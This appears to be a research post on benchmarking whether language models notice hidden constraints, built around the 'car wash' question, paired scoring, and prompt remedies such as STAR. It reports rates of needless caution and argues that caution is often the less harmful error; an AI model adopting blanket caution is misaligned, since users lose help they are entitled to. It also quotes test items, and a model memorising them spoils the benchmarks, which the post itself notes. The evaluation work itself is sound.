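| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.935 | 0.055 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.910 | 0.090 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.805 | 0.115 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.705 | 0.095 |
| Always cautious | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

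### How a one-sided test flatters a cautious model

A test that contains only questions with a hidden constraint measures pA and nothing else. The always-cautious model would score 100% on it without considering a single constraint. A little algebra shows when such a test is too generous:

pA − balanced accuracy = ½ [pR − (1 − pA)]

pR is the rate of needless caution, and 1 − pA is the rate of missed constraints. A one-sided test overstates the score of any model that is needlessly cautious more often than it misses a constraint, as all ten models were. Claude Opus 4.6 missed no constraints and was needlessly cautious 18% of the time, so its one-sided score is 9 points too high, half of 18.

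The models also rank differently on balanced accuracy than on pA. Claude Opus 4.6 falls from first to fourth, GPT-5.4 falls from seventh to ninth, and DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second.

In 81 of the 100 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the right action both with and without the constraint. In the other 19, it usually made the cautious choice in both versions. It may have recognised the constraint in some of those 19, but its correct answers aren't evidence that it did, because it usually gave the same answer when there was no constraint.

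However, needless caution is often the less harmful mistake. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets the card, but someone who walks there to wash the car has left the car at home. Selectivity counts the two errors equally. A model that is unsure about the situation might reasonably choose the cautious option, so low selectivity does not always mean bad advice. It does mean that the answers depend less on the constraint than a one-sided score suggests.

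The human figures are also biased upward, because the same ratings were used to choose the scenarios. At least four of five raters had to agree on each version, so the raters' selectivity could not have been lower than 0.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro's published selectivity is slightly higher than the raters' (0.876 against 0.867), but the difference is well within the margin of error.

Some models still made the original type of mistake in July 2026. In the 16 scenarios where something has to be at the destination, the average pA was 0.73, compared with at least 0.92 for every other type of constraint. GPT-5.4 scored 0.47 and Llama 4 Scout 0.28. When the errand was to have new tyres put on a car at a shop across the street, models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in these 16 scenarios when the constraint applied.

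Stating the constraint helped the models that had missed it. Adding a clause saying, for example, that the couch is far too heavy to carry raised Llama 4 Scout's pA from 0.80 to 0.97. Adding a clause about the couch's light grey cover made no difference. So Llama could usually act on the constraint but often did not apply it until the text mentioned it. Similarly, Gemini 3 Pro followed more norms in simulated scenes once it had the relevant facts.

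### Is the number to blame?

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, attribute such failures to prominent details such as "50 meters", which lead a model to calculate instead of checking whether the plan can work. They wrote 1,145 requests that contain an impossible premise and, on average, six numbers. For example, people try to carry water in a slotted spoon, refuel an electric car at a petrol station, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, but recognised the problem and declined to go along with it in only 55% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 46%.

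The models did worse on requests with more numbers. This is only a correlation, because the researchers compared different requests and did not add numbers to the same one. Li and colleagues tested this more directly by masking the distance in the car wash question, which moved all seven models toward driving. In 19 HOB scenarios with a strong, medium or weak lure, accuracy rose from 70% with the strong lure to 84% with the weak one. A weak lure can also contain a number, as when the car wash is two miles away, so the lure's effect seems to come from what the number suggests rather than from its presence.

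Wu and colleagues also report that models often recognise the problem and comply anyway, at a rate of 86% for GLM-5.1 and 53% for Claude Opus 4.7. But they leave out every case in which a model recognised the problem and declined. Including those cases lowers the rates to roughly 60% for GLM-5.1 and below 20% for Claude Opus 4.7. The requests are also unusually hard, because the researchers kept only those that had fooled a strong model.

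Their remedy, a short instruction to check first whether the task is feasible, substantially raised the scores of both models they tried it on. However, the test set contains no ordinary requests to compare against, so it is unclear whether the instruction made the models better at spotting infeasible tasks or just more likely to object to any task.

### Naming the task before answering

Jo, who develops the interview-coaching program InterviewMate, tested how the structure of the prompt affects the answer by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question, with a distance of 100 metres, 20 times per condition. Without further instructions, the model never chose driving. Telling it to act as an expert adviser didn't help. When it also had to go through the situation, task, action and result, a job-interview scheme known as STAR, it chose driving in 85% of trials. Giving it facts about the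 user instead, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised the rate to only 30%.

Jo attributes the effect to the second step, in which the model has to write down the task. In all 17 successful trials, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it wrote about getting the person there. This fits the explanation, but a model that was already going to answer correctly might also describe the task correctly, so the wording may not have caused the right answer.

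A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), found that the remedy can lose most of its effect inside a longer prompt. With the short STAR prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose driving in all 100 trials. With the same STAR steps inside InterviewMate's prompt of more than 60 lines, it chose driving in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another. In a separate trial, the model's answer began with "Short answer: Walk", then went through the steps, stated that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by telling the user to drive.

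Jo calls this dilution, but the long prompt also instructed the model to play a job candidate and to lead with specifics, which may have led it to answer before reasoning. A long prompt without these instructions might have done no harm. The follow-up also included no trials of Claude Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so that model might have answered correctly anyway.

Neither of Jo's experiments includes an errand for which walking is the right choice, so we can't tell whether STAR made the models think about the car or made them more inclined to recommend driving.

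### The remedies under paired scoring

Nobody has tested Jo's or Wu's exact prompts on minimal pairs, but Li and colleagues tested similar ones. They told GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1 to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal down into steps or resources. The last instruction is the closest to STAR. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction reliably improved selectivity, which rose from 0.84 to about 0.88 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break down the goal.

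Another instruction to the models was to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable, and to check whether their answer would still work. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1's pA hardly changed, but its pR rose by 0.31 and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. The instruction would have seemed harmless in a test without the edited versions.

Claude Opus 4.6 had no room to improve on pA, but GPT-5.4 did, because it missed more than half of the constraints of the car wash type. Even so, each instruction raised GPT-5.4's overall pA by only 0.004.

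If Jo is right that answering first stops STAR from working, the answer format in CORE-100 may have weakened the instructions too. Models had to give their choice on the first line, so any reasoning had to happen before the visible answer. That could explain why the only reliable gain was in DeepSeek R1, which is built to reason before it answers. But GPT-OSS-120B also reasons first, and it did slightly worse when told to break down the goal.

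The instruction to list conditions looked more useful on HOB, which lets models answer freely. The share of questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten tries rose from 66% to 75%. It improved on questions both with and without the constraint, so added caution cannot explain the gain. Llama 4 Scout's overall score also rose, but only because it did better on questions without a constraint. Its score on questions with one fell from 67% to 57%. Scoring the two kinds of question separately therefore supports the instruction for GPT-5.4 on HOB, but not for Llama. GPT-5.4's gain disappeared on CORE-100, whose pairs are better controlled.

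There is good evidence that a nearby destination distracts models, but not yet that the remedies work. Structured prompts can clearly change the answer to the original question, but it is unproven whether they help models respond to a constraint only when there is one.

### The newest models have heard this one

The most recent models choose driving. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, an undated online debate between models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 all chose driving and explained that the car had to be at the car wash. GPT-5.2, which had failed all ten times in February, chose driving in a later Opper poll, *I want to wash my car*. In another Opper poll, two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, still chose walking.

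These are single answers to a question that has become famous. Claude Fable 5 called it a "classic trick question". In another poll on Opper's site, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which can search the web, supported its answer by citing the published car wash test and the models that pass it. A model may therefore have worked out that the car must come along, or it may have learned that the answer to this question is "drive". The gift card version would help distinguish these cases, since a model that had only learned the answer might well recommend driving in that version too.

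OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than its earlier models at using context to fill in routine gaps in instructions, which is roughly the ability the car wash question requires. But this claim is general and comes from the company that sells the model, so it can't replace a score. The latest paired results appear to be those that Li and colleagues collected in July 2026.

### A ladder, lent or given

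Paired scoring could also show whether a model notices norm violations, including ones nobody asks about. The following pair is an invented example and does not come from any of the tests.

- *Lent.* "My neighbour lent me her ladder. My brother across the road needs one this weekend. Should I carry it over, or should he come and get it?"
- *Given.* "My neighbour gave me her ladder. My brother across the road needs one this weekend. Should I carry it over, or should he come and get it?"

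The user asks only about convenience. In the first version, many people would expect the user to ask the neighbour before passing her ladder on to someone else. In the second, the ladder belongs to the user, and asking her permission would be odd. Neither option mentions permission, so a model that brings it up does so unprompted.

pA is the share of replies to the first version that tell the user to ask the neighbour, and pR is the same share for the second version. Suppose one model gives this advice in 90% of replies to the first version and 60% of replies to the second. Its selectivity is 0.30 and its balanced accuracy is 0.65. Another model gives it in 70% and 5% of replies, for a selectivity of 0.65 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.83. A test with only the borrowed ladder would rank the first model higher, although that model usually recommends asking permission even when nobody's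 permission is needed.

Researchers would first have to check that people agree about the norm. Some may think it is fine for a brother to use a borrowed ladder for a weekend, and if enough raters thought so, researchers would have to drop the pair. The test would also need many pairs about different norms, partly because a single well-known pair would soon stop being a useful test, as the car wash question did. The method would also suit exceptions to social rules, since changing a single fact can justify breaking a rule.

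Scoring needs to be done equally carefully. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to the edited versions, in which the constraint no longer applied, but its instructions still described the constraint. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no errors when it was given only the question, the correct answer and the model's response. A judge for the ladder pair should likewise check only whether the reply tells the user to ask the neighbour, and should not be given a general rule about borrowed things.

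If a model's answer to the first version doesn't mention the neighbour, researchers can check whether the model knows the norm by asking about it directly in new conversations. They can ask whether it is all right to pass on a borrowed ladder without asking the owner, and whether it is all right to pass on a ladder that was a gift.
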